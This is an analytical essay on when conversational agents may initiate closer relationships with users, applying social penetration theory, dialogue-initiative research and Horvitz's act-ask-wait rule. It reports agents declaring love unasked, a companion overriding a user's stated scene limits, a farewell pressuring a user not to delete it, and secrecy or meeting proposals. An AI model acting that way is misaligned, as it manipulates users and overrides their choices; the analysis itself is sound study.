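# When Conversational Agents Should Take the Initiative to Escalate a Relationship

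## What counts as escalating a relationship, and who started it

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in natural language, by text or by voice. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and do tasks, while companion apps offer their agent as a friend, partner or confidant. Both kinds sometimes make a relationship closer by flirting, declaring love, suggesting that a conversation be kept private or proposing a meeting. Only some users have asked for this. To decide which of these steps an agent may take on its own, we first need to define what counts as a step and how to tell who took it.

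### Assistants, companions and personas

With a general assistant, the session closes once the user gets an answer, while makers build a companion around a persistent character and a continuing relationship (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) distinguishes companions by what they offer, which is the company of a friend, mentor, relative or lover. Many let the user choose the companion's background, voice and looks.

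People have romances with general assistants as well as with companion apps. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with sixteen people who had had a romance with an agent as young adults. Six of them had it with a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok), and a study of companion apps alone would have missed all six. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and wrote directly to people who had posted about such relationships, so the proportion says little about how common these romances are among users generally. The paper also cites a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked with a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

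A persona is the character an agent plays. The company, the user or a third party may write it. Replika gives each user a single companion to customise. On Character.AI, people write characters and share them, and a creator has to supply only a name and a greeting. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the definitions of 5,761,412 of these characters. A flirtatious line on such a platform can therefore have several authors: the company that trained the model, the stranger who wrote the character and the user who picked it. Kieserman and colleagues also read Reddit posts by the platform's users, who disagreed about which of the three to hold responsible for unwanted output.

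### Three ways an agent can move first

The simplest way for an agent to escalate a relationship is to add something the user didn't ask for to a reply. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants got an essay back from her assistant with thanks to "my human partner" at the end, and that line began the romance.

An agent can also write while the user is away. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) relayed a Business Insider report that Meta was working on chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram that would message users first to draw them back. According to The Decoder, the bots could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up.

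Finally, a scripted persona can escalate the relationship before the user types anything. A conversation on Character.AI usually opens with a greeting written by the character's creator, who can write the character as a stranger or as the user's husband.

A person chooses the words of a scripted greeting, and a message to an absent user follows at least a rule about timing. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how agents send unrequested messages, describes several such rules: the companion Miru checks whether the user has recently been active, Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. But a line inside a reply often comes from the model's training, without anyone having written it or set a rule for it.

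Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and so learns how people flirt, among much else. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of example conversations that show how the agent should answer and, for a companion, what character it should play. Then people, or other models, compare answers to the same message and mark the better one. A company can add user signals such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a return visit. A second model, the reward model, learns from these data to predict approval and score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring answers more likely. If declarations of love raise the score, the agent will make more of them,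 even if nobody decided that it should.

### How relationships get closer

In 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close through self-disclosure, or telling each other about themselves, and that this disclosure grows in breadth and depth. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, defines breadth as the variety of topics, the detail within each and the time the parties spend on it, and depth as how personal or intimate the information seems.

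Altman and Taylor compared a person to an onion. *Social penetration theory* (Punyanunt-Carter, 2022) describes how people begin at the outer layers with talk about the weather and move on to tastes and feelings, where many friendships stay. Some pairs go on to share private matters, and a few reach a core where each can predict how the other will react. Along the way, they weigh the possible benefits of a disclosure against its possible drawbacks. Disclosure progresses quickly at first and slows near the inner layers, according to a textbook outline from A First Look, and social norms hold people back from telling too much too early. Withdrawal, which the theory calls depenetration, also happens layer by layer.

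Later researchers objected to the idea that relationships progress in a straight line. They think relationships jump back and forth between stages, as people withdraw for a while and then approach again. If they are right, one step closer doesn't justify the next, and a user may not want the same closeness today as last week.

In this theory, whether a message escalates a relationship depends on where the relationship already stands. "Sleep well, darling" is an escalation from an agent that has spent a week on someone's tax return, but not from one that the user has called darling since the spring.

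An agent can also change a relationship without revealing anything new about itself, for example by proposing to keep the conversation from the user's husband or by naming a café and a time to meet. Relational escalation should therefore be defined more widely than disclosure, as a step that makes a relationship closer, more exclusive or more consequential.

That definition leaves open who takes the step, and researchers use the word for steps by either users or agents. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour in language models, uses "relationship escalation" for what users do when they move from practical questions to emotional sharing, give the agent a name or call it a friend. Chen and Hiniker use "escalation" for what the agents did. Evidence that users escalate therefore doesn't show whether agents initiate escalation.

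Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, define reciprocity of disclosure as responding to a self-disclosure with one of equal intimacy. This reciprocity drives much of the deepening of relationships between people, and it also affects people who talk to machines. *Disclosure decisions* describes an experiment in which a computer gave some information about itself before each question. For example, it said that it could run at 266 MHz but rarely got to use its full potential, and then asked for the participant's biggest disappointment in life. Participants disclosed more than they did when the computer only asked questions. A personal remark from an agent can therefore lead a user to disclose something they had not planned to share.

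Reciprocity between a person and an agent is also lopsided. Ferland and colleagues had people talk to a daily planner that a hidden human operated. The planner had minimal social ability and did not reciprocate, yet users told it about themselves fairly often and kept doing so over several sessions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users tell agents highly personal things that they would not tell another person. A user can disclose on the first evening what two friends would take a year to share. An agent that matched those disclosures would move through the layers of intimacy just as quickly, while seeming only to reciprocate.

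It is unsettled whether people like being matched. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 university students one short scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences. When the counsellor looked like a machine, the students felt the most intimacy if it disclosed a little, and less if it disclosed a lot. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. The students did not judge the deeper disclosures more inappropriate, so they did not attribute the drop in intimacy to bad manners. The study covered only one session, so it cannot show how people would respond to such disclosures over months.

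### Warmth, manners, check-ins and plot turns

One way to test whether a line escalates a relationship is to suppose that the user goes along with it. The line was an escalation if that changes the relationship between the user and the agent, gives other people less of a place in the user's life, or gives the user something to do outside the chat. Much friendly talk does none of these things. "Congratulations, you worked hard for that" is warm and "it was a pleasure to help" is polite, but agreeing with either leaves the relationship as it was.

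A routine check-in follows up on something the user said, such as asking "how did it go?" on Wednesday after they mentioned a job interview on Monday. Companions also send messages unrelated to any task, and *A Life of Its Own* points out that this changes how users judge the contact. A user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to help. One such message is still only warm. If the companion sends one every night and sounds hurt whenever the user doesn't reply, it begins to claim a place in the user's day, a change that no single message would reveal.

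In agreed fiction, a character may propose marriage to the user's character, and if the user set up a romance, that is the kind of story they wanted. No fixed limit will suit every story. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users who thought the role-play turned too sexual or violent, and many who thought it did not go far enough. A line leaves the fiction when it addresses the person at the keyboard or makes a claim that still holds after the scene ends. A pirate captain can swear his first mate to secrecy as part of the plot, but the agent has left the fiction if it asks the user to hide the app from her mother. The terms the user sets for the story also matter. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants set up a scene with separate bedrooms, and the companion wrote herself into his bed.

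### Who has the initiative

Initiative is control over what happens next in an interaction, and whoever introduces the next step has it. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) defines it similarly, as control over the direction of the dialogue flow. In a mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system can introduce the next step.

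Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, identified who had control in each of 1,862 turns of conversation between people. They sorted utterances into assertions, commands, questions and prompts, where a prompt is a "yeah" or "uh-huh" with no content of its own. Whoever asserts, commands or asks has control, except when the utterance only responds to the other party. Control shifts when the person who has it yields it to the listener with a prompt, when that person adds nothing new and only repeats or sums up, or when the listener interrupts. Interruptions made up 38% of the shifts in calls to a radio programme about money. Walker and Whittaker argue that speakers seem to have control because listeners, who can interrupt at any moment, allow it. This is a limited kind of permission, so a user who types "ok" has let the agent take control of the conversation but has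 not agreed to anything else.

In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown draw a finer distinction between dialogue initiative, which is leading the conversation, and task initiative, which is leading in proposing what the parties should do. In their example, a student plans to take a course and asks who teaches it. An adviser who only gives the name takes neither initiative. An adviser who replies that the student lacks the prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, and one who also recommends another course takes both. In a set of dialogues about planning freight trains, different speakers held the two initiatives in about a quarter of the turns.

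Applied to relationships, this distinction separates a friendly question from a relational step. "Do you have brothers or sisters?" only takes the lead in the conversation, while "Let's be a couple" also proposes what the two speakers should be to each other. A speaker can explicitly hand over both kinds of lead, as in Chu-Carroll and Brown's example, "Any suggestions?" But a user who asks that about the weekend is inviting suggestions about the weekend, not about the relationship.

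Careful readers will still disagree about who led. When three coders labelled about a tenth of the train dialogues, their kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. Kappa can mislead when nearly all cases fall in one category, as they did here for task initiative, so 0.57 may understate their agreement. Even so, courtship is less clear-cut than freight, so coders may find it harder to agree on who led.

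### Six degrees of prompting

The user's behavior before the agent escalates the relationship matters more than who spoke first. In each example below, the agent escalates by telling the user that it loves them.

| Degree | What the user did beforehand | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Asked for this step | A user writes "say you love me", and the agent says it. |
| Covered by standing permission | Consented in advance through a setting, a product choice or an agreed role-play | A user turns on "romantic partner, openly affectionate" on Monday, and the agent declares love on Tuesday. |
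| Taken first by the user | Took the same step | A user writes "I love you", and the agent answers in kind. |
| Inferred from hints | Did something that might suggest a wish for it | A user remarks that nobody else listens to him so well, and the agent declares love. |
| Unprompted | Did nothing that bears on it | A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the agent adds that it loves her. |
| Against a stated refusal | Said no to it | A user wrote "let's keep this friendly" last week, and tonight the agent declares love. |

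A step is unprompted when the user did not request it, take it first, or allow it through a setting that clearly covers it. Strictly, this includes steps based on hints and steps taken despite a refusal. These have separate rows because a hint is some evidence that the user wants the step, though the agent may misread it, while a refusal is evidence that the user does not.

The user's later answer does not change the degree. The woman whose essay came back with thanks to a partner asked what the line meant. The assistant then asked whether she was willing, and she said yes. Her agreement made the romance mutual, but she still had not requested the first line.

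Standing permission already covers some routine contact from assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* presented a feature that would do research and deliver regular updates even when the user wasn't asking. OpenAI is now retiring the feature, and its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, directs people who liked the updates to ask for a scheduled daily briefing. That request plainly covers a morning digest of errands and appointments from the user's email, but not a line about having missed the user. Meta's threshold of five messages in 14 days gives weaker grounds for contact. Sending five messages shows an interest in talking, but only hints that the user would like the bot to write first.

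A refusal affects what an agent does only as long as the system keeps a record of it. The systems in *A Life of Its Own* handle refusals very differently. When a user declines a mini-game, N.E.K.O only waits longer before the next invitation. In other systems, a refusal changes what the agent suggests from then on, or goes into the agent's record of how close it and the user are, which may be hidden from the user. Once the record of a refusal lapses, the agent will repeat the step as though the user had never objected, even though for the user the step still goes against a refusal.

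The scale orders steps by how much the user did to bring them about. Whether an agent should take a step also depends on how sure it is of what the user wants and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Two hard cases

A friendly user might thank the agent, joke with it, ask how it is, end her messages with a heart and one evening tell it about her divorce. None of this requests or initiates romance, and an agent that answers in the same tone is matching her friendliness. Her account of the divorce is the most likely to mislead the agent, because between people, confiding something like that often invites the other person to confide in return. But people also confided in Ferland and colleagues' daily planner, which gave them nothing back, so confiding in an agent is weak evidence that someone wants to be closer to it. If the agent declared its love to this user, it would be relying on hints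 at best. "I love talking to you" would be a stronger hint, but she would still only be saying that she enjoys the conversations.

A user who chose a "girlfriend" persona but talks only about work is harder to classify. His choice plainly permits ordinary affection, such as a pet name, a warm good morning or a question about his day, and the better reading is that it permits nothing more. It is only a weak hint that he wants sexual talk or a demand for exclusivity. One could argue that it permits much more than ordinary affection, since everyone knows what "girlfriend" means and expects a girlfriend persona to show love. But people often choose a persona without knowing what is in it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants began a relationship with a character from a book she did not know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later told her to change her dress before a party. The user's weeks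 of talk about spreadsheets are also evidence of what he wants, and they are more recent than his choice of persona. The agent could ask him, though asking about sex is itself a step he may not want.

### Intimacy, secrecy and plans to meet

The steps with the most at stake are those towards intimacy, secrecy and meeting in person. Intimacy includes flirtation, declarations of love and sexual talk, and it mainly affects the user and any human partner they have. It is the easiest of the three to reverse, since the user can say no, change a setting or delete the app, though doing so does not undo their feelings. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had already decided to delete her companion when its farewell made her doubt the decision.

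Secrecy begins when an agent proposes to keep the relationship, or something said in it, from other people. It affects the people it leaves out, perhaps a parent, a spouse or a doctor, who cannot object to what they do not know about. It is also hard to reverse, because the user has to reveal what was hidden and explain why they hid it. Until then, nobody outside the chat can notice that something is going wrong.

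In an in-person plan, the agent proposes a place or time to meet, or presses the user to come. The agent has no body, so its promise to meet is false, but the user may act on it by spending money, leaving home at night without telling anyone, or ringing the bell at a stranger's address. A correction can cancel the plan before the user leaves, but it cannot undo an accident on the way or a confrontation at the door.

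## How an agent decides to act, ask or wait

An agent that is unsure what a user wants can act, ask the user or do nothing. In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave designers of office software a rule for making this choice, at a time when the worst likely mistake was opening an unwanted calendar window. Researchers still build on that rule for proactive assistants, which offer help before anyone asks. The rule also gives a way to think about when an agent may take a relational step.

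### The debate over software agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate about whether software should act on its user's behalf. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the result at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder, for example, showed films as dots on a chart, and the user dragged sliders until only a few were left. He thought people who can control and predict a program will take responsibility for what they do with it.

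Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that the Web was too large and changed too fast for anyone to manage by hand, so people would have to delegate. One of her group's agents, Letizia, noted which pages a user read and looked ahead for links on the same subjects. Another, Yenta, searched users' email and files for their interests and introduced people who shared a rare interest.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and said that users should be able to hand over tasks but must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He rejected human-like characters because he thought they deceive users and weaken their sense of responsibility, and Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible. A companion app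 conflicts with both views on this point because its users come for a human-like character.

### Allen's four levels of initiative

Mixed-initiative interaction offered a way to combine the two approaches. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Jiang and Arkin trace the term to a 1970 paper by Carbonell about a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Hearst introduced three essays on the subject and suggested that it might link artificial intelligence with the study of how people use computers. James Allen of the University of Rochester wrote one of the essays, and *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) sets out his four levels of initiative.

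The lowest level is unsolicited reporting, in which one party volunteers information, such as a change of plan. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, give the example of a caller to an automated pizza line who hears "What size?" and asks for sausage. The system notes the topping and repeats its question. At the next level, subdialogue initiation, an agent starts a short exchange to clarify something and keeps the initiative until the matter is resolved. People often do this too. In a study of people planning together, clarification made up 27% of the interactions, more than any other type of mixed initiative.

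With fixed subtask initiative, an agent takes charge of a predefined part of the job and then hands control back. At the highest level, the parties negotiate who should lead. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' example, a husband and wife both have news, and he asks whether she wants to go first.

Allen's levels all assume that the parties are working on a task together. An agent that says "Let's be a couple" isn't reporting something the user needs for a task, clarifying a request, or starting a subtask that ends with control returning to the user. Negotiated initiative comes closest, but the husband and wife are settling who speaks first, and they already agree that they are married. The levels also describe only how an agent can take the lead. Horvitz took up the question of when it should.

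### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. Horvitz's group had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. So that the classifier could keep learning, LookOut stored a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

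When the estimate was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. When the estimate was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. When it was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon.

Users could also switch on an animated character that spoke and listened. Horvitz wanted it to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler". If the user ignored its question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the user seemed likely to want the service, or said "hmmm". Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to make its offer when the message was longer.

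LookOut never became a product, but in *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture on proactive design, Mutlu finds its pattern in many later products. Google Maps, for example, reroutes a driver around a closed road without asking, asks before switching to a route that would save five minutes, and only shows the traffic when its confidence is low.

### The rule for acting or waiting

Let G be a goal the user may have, such as scheduling a meeting, and E the evidence for it, such as the words of an email. Then p(G|E) is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence. The agent either acts (A) or does not (¬A), and the user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is. The numbers below are invented for a calendar assistant. The last row, for asking first (D, for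 dialogue), is used later.

| What the agent does | User wants to schedule (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.6 |
| Does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.5 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |
| Asks first (D) | u(D,G) = 0.9 | u(D,¬G) = 0.8 |

The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. With p as shorthand for p(G|E), acting and waiting are worth:

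EU(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The agent should take whichever option has the higher expected utility. If there is a 30% chance that the user wants to schedule something, opening the calendar is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and doing nothing is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, so the agent should wait. At 50%, acting is worth 0.80 and waiting 0.70, so it should act. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives the threshold p*, at which the options are equally good:

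p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

In the example this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The user loses 0.3 when the calendar opens for no reason, and 0.5 when it stays shut and they have to do the work by hand.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of these two losses. If they are equal, the agent should act once the user is more likely than not to have the goal. If an unwelcome declaration of love is nine times as bad as a welcome one left unsaid, the agent would have to be 90% sure that the declaration is welcome before making it.

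### Asking as a third option

A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but it is also a little worse than simply doing what the user wanted. Horvitz therefore gave dialogue its own two utilities and its own expected utility:

EU(D) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

There are now two thresholds, both calculated with the formula for p*. Replacing acting with asking gives the threshold between waiting and asking, (0.9 − 0.8) / [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.2. Replacing waiting with asking gives the threshold between asking and acting, (0.8 − 0.6) / [(0.8 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.67. The calendar assistant waits below 0.2, asks from 0.2 to 0.67 and acts above 0.67.

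When the assistant can ask, it does so at a probability of 0.4, where it would otherwise have opened the calendar, and at 0.3, where it would have kept quiet. Asking helps most at 0.375, the old threshold between acting and waiting. At that point, acting and waiting are each worth 0.75, and asking is worth about 0.84.

### How context moves the thresholds

The utilities depend on the user's situation, so the thresholds do too. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else and less when a large screen has room for it. A missed opportunity to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. Horvitz gives these three examples, and the table gives illustrative numbers for them.

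| Situation | Utility that changes | p* without asking | Waits below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| User is concentrating | u(A,¬G) falls to 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Screen is large | u(A,¬G) rises to 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| User is in a hurry | u(¬A,G) falls to 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The value of asking is too high in the second row, because a question also interrupts someone who is concentrating. If u(D,¬G) drops from 0.8 to 0.7 as well, the assistant should wait until the probability reaches 0.33.

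High stakes can raise or lower the threshold for acting. Mutlu's lecture uses the example of the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls the emergency services if they don't answer within 60 seconds. Mutlu describes the watch's threshold as high, but Horvitz's formula implies a low one. A needless call is embarrassing and a missed one can be fatal, so the watch should call even when it is far from sure. The same reasoning explains why the watch treats silence as a reason to call, while LookOut treated it as a no. For a relational step, a missed chance does little harm and an unwanted step may do a lot, so LookOut is the better model.

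### Estimating what the user wants

A threshold is only useful if the agent's probabilities are about right. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested this with a newer version of the rule. Their agent estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer of it. It speaks only if

p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help)]

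where C is the cost of each mistake. With the calendar's costs of 0.3 and 0.5, and a user who certainly needs help, the threshold is again 0.375. If there is only a 20% chance that the user needs help, it rises to 0.75.

Fu and colleagues tested their agent and several others on recorded sequences of coding, writing and daily activities, with a panel of three language models judging when help was needed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, caught about 98% of those moments, but more than half of their offers were false alarms, compared with 23% of the new agent's. The training seems to have mattered more than the formula. When Fu and colleagues tested the thresholds on their own, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the moments when help was needed, while the adjustable one caught 72% and raised more false alarms. They attribute the adjustable threshold's worse results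 to poor estimates of need.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software in simulations lasting several days, and found that these newer agents also had shortcomings in how they took initiative.

It is harder to estimate whether a user wants romance than whether they want to open a calendar. LookOut was trained on hundreds of labelled messages, and its predictions could then be checked against whether the user opened the calendar unaided. A companion's predictions can't be checked this way after it has flirted, because the flirting may have influenced what the user does next.

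### The principles that matter for relationships

An agent using the formula can choose only among the options that its designers have built. Horvitz also listed twelve principles for designing these options, and several apply to relationships.

He advised using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while taking into account the risk of bothering the user needlessly. So a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from this principle and values a question by how much its answer improves the agent's later decisions.

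*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent built on the same idea. The agent lists what the user might mean, simulates the answer to a possible question under each interpretation, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

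In another test, the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer. The agent then often skipped the question, because acting and being corrected worked just as well. This fits Horvitz's advice to make wrong guesses easy to recover from. Even when LookOut got an appointment wrong, the user ended up near the right part of the calendar with a draft to edit. An agent can similarly drop a joke that turns out to be slightly too familiar. A declaration of love is harder to take back, and telling the user it was only a check may hurt them more than the declaration did.

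Horvitz also wanted users to be able to start and stop a service easily. A LookOut user could say "no", "nah" or "go away", or just close the message, and the character nodded and left. By contrast, a companion's farewell made one of Chen and Hiniker's participants doubt her decision to delete it. Making it easy to leave also reduces the harm from the agent's other mistakes, since the user can end them sooner.

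When an agent is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, if a user tells a companion agent that nobody else listens to him so well, it can thank him and ask about his day. That response suits him whether he is hinting at romance or is only tired. Asking whether he is falling in love would be more precise, but much worse if he isn't.

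The last of these principles is socially appropriate behaviour, by which Horvitz meant the courtesies that people expect of a benevolent assistant. People know what manners to expect of a butler, but a companion's manners depend on its persona. For example, a companion playing a jealous boyfriend is in character when it asks where the user has been. The principle therefore doesn't help much until someone has decided which characters an agent should play.

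### Three assumptions behind the rule

Horvitz's rule assumes the user has a goal before the agent acts. When an email about lunch on Thursday arrives, the user either wants the lunch in the calendar or does not, and the agent does not change that by opening a window. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where the user has a fixed intent from the start and always opens the conversation with a request.

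An agent can also introduce a new goal. One older definition that Jiang and Arkin collect describes initiative as taking control of a conversation "by presenting a goal to achieve". LookOut only helped with goals the user might already have had, whereas an agent that declares its love presents a new one, which the user may come to want only because the agent brought it up.

This is a particular problem for Fu and colleagues' version, because an agent can correctly predict that a user will say yes to something the user did not want until asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that acceptance rates alone cannot show whether an agent's initiative was worthwhile. It also considers whether the user authorised the step, whether it is reversible, what it does for the user in the long run, and what would have happened without it.

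Asking also has to leave the user little worse off than the best response would. In the calendar example, a question is worth 0.1 less to the user than the best response, whether or not they want to schedule anything. If the difference were 0.2, asking would never be the best option, and the assistant would go back to the single threshold of 0.375. Answering "no" to "Shall I open your calendar?" leaves everything as it was, but asking "Do you want us to be more than friends?" may change the friendship whatever the answer is.

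The rule also assumes that the utilities are the user's. Horvitz wrote that an agent should act only when it expects acting to be better than inaction "for the user", and LookOut let people set the utilities or the two thresholds. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise give the agent the same reward as the user and let the user set the penalty for asking questions. But the formula also works with someone else's utilities. Suppose a company earns more the longer people stay in the app, and so counts an unwanted calendar window as no loss. It raises u(A,¬G) from 0.6 to 0.9, which is also the utility of correctly doing nothing. The threshold then falls to zero, and the assistant opens the calendar for every email that has any chance of being about a meeting.

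## What studies of proactive and relationship-building agents found

Applying Horvitz's rule requires estimates of how much people gain from initiative they welcome and how much they mind initiative they don't. User studies provide some of these estimates. Many of the studies involve programming, where an assistant can see the work in progress and researchers can count how many tests the finished code passes. Other studies examine agents that track how close their relationship with the user is and choose what to say accordingly.

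### Programming assistants that speak up

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students in the United States two 20-minute coding sessions. In one, the students used a chatbot that answered only when asked, and in the other, an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could see the student's code. It made no suggestions while the student was typing or for five seconds afterwards. If the student sat idle, it offered up to three suggestions, at most once every 20 seconds. When the student's program failed with an error, the assistant offered help immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

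Each student got one of three versions of this assistant. The basic version worked as described above. The second could also show how a suggestion would change the student's own code. The third, "persistent" version waited 5 seconds between offers instead of 20, offered up to five suggestions at a time and lacked some of the guiding prompts.

| Version | Rise in tests passed, against the ordinary chatbot | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
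|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version helped students about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of them preferred it, and they often found it "distracting" and "annoying". So an agent can help people and still be unwelcome. With code, the help may be worth the annoyance, because the code passes its tests whether or not the student welcomed the help. A declaration of love has no such separate benefit, because most of its value depends on the other person wanting it.

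The ordinary chatbot could not see the student's code, so some of the assistant's advantage over it may come from seeing the code rather than from speaking first. One student preferred the assistant because "it had more context". All three versions of the assistant could see the code, so the study gives better evidence that too many offers annoy people than that unasked offers help them. But the persistent version differed from the basic one in several ways, which Chen and colleagues did not test separately.

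Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic one (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, but if they are real, a company that treated opened suggestions as a sign of interest would have picked the version students liked least. Across all versions, students pressed "accept" 69 times and "delete" only six times, although many disliked the persistent assistant, so a lack of rejections is weak evidence of approval.

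*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied whether it helps to see what a proactive agent is doing. The 18 participants each programmed with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to prompts and comments in the code. The second started conversations and edited the code by itself, without showing where it was working. Participants took less time to understand its responses, but it disrupted their work and they lost track of what it was doing. The third had a visible cursor and could attach its messages to particular places in the code. It disrupted participants much less than the second, and they felt more as if they were working with a partner than using a tool. But some participants came to understand their own code less well and worried about maintaining it.

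### What made an offer welcome

Both teams tried to time their offers well. Pu and colleagues placed them at the boundaries between tasks, because earlier research had found that interruptions disrupt people more when their mental load is high, and that developers need significant time to resume their work. The assistant in Chen and colleagues' study could also respond to failed runs. An error message is good evidence that a programmer needs help, and the agent usually has no part in causing it. Relationships provide few signals this clear. For example, a user who hasn't written for two days may be lonely, busy or on holiday.

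It also helps if people can ignore an offer without consequence. One of Mutlu's examples is Gmail's Smart Compose, which shows suggested words in grey that a user can ignore by continuing to type. The one-line summaries in Chen and colleagues' assistant worked in much the same way. A companion's "good morning" is almost as easy to ignore, since many people would feel free to leave it unanswered. "I love you" is harder to ignore because silence is a kind of answer.

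Mutlu also lists how well a system knows its user as one reason for it to act more readily, so the same feature might act without asking for an experienced user but ask a new one first. This makes sense for a calendar but could mislead in a relationship, because the agent would take its boldest steps with the users it had talked to longest, even though it may have learned only which topics they enjoy, such as football.

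Several students asked for a way to turn the suggestions off or change how often they appeared. One said, "sometimes I found it useful and sometimes I didn't". Chen and colleagues had left out an off switch to see how people used the assistant. In a product, a switch would also give the company clearer evidence of what the user wants than a count of opened suggestions.

### How REA weighed a question against closeness

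Unlike a programming assistant, an estate agent needs to know how close its relationship with a buyer is, because the buyer may not want to discuss money with a stranger. Cassell and Bickmore (2003), in *Negotiated Collusion*, describe REA, a life-sized animated estate agent that they built at the MIT Media Lab to interview people looking for a home. They had studied how human estate agents interview buyers. In one recorded conversation, an agent chatted with a newly married couple about their wedding and the baby they were expecting, and so learned how soon they would need a house.

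REA's planner used the idea of "face", which the sociologist Erving Goffman defined as the positive social value a person claims in an encounter. Brown and Levinson, who developed a theory of politeness from it, distinguished the desire for other people's esteem from the desire for autonomy. They held that how much a remark threatens face depends on the power and social distance between the speakers and on how much the remark imposes. Svennevig added that the relationship changes what counts as a threat. For example, close friends may take a request as confirming their friendship.

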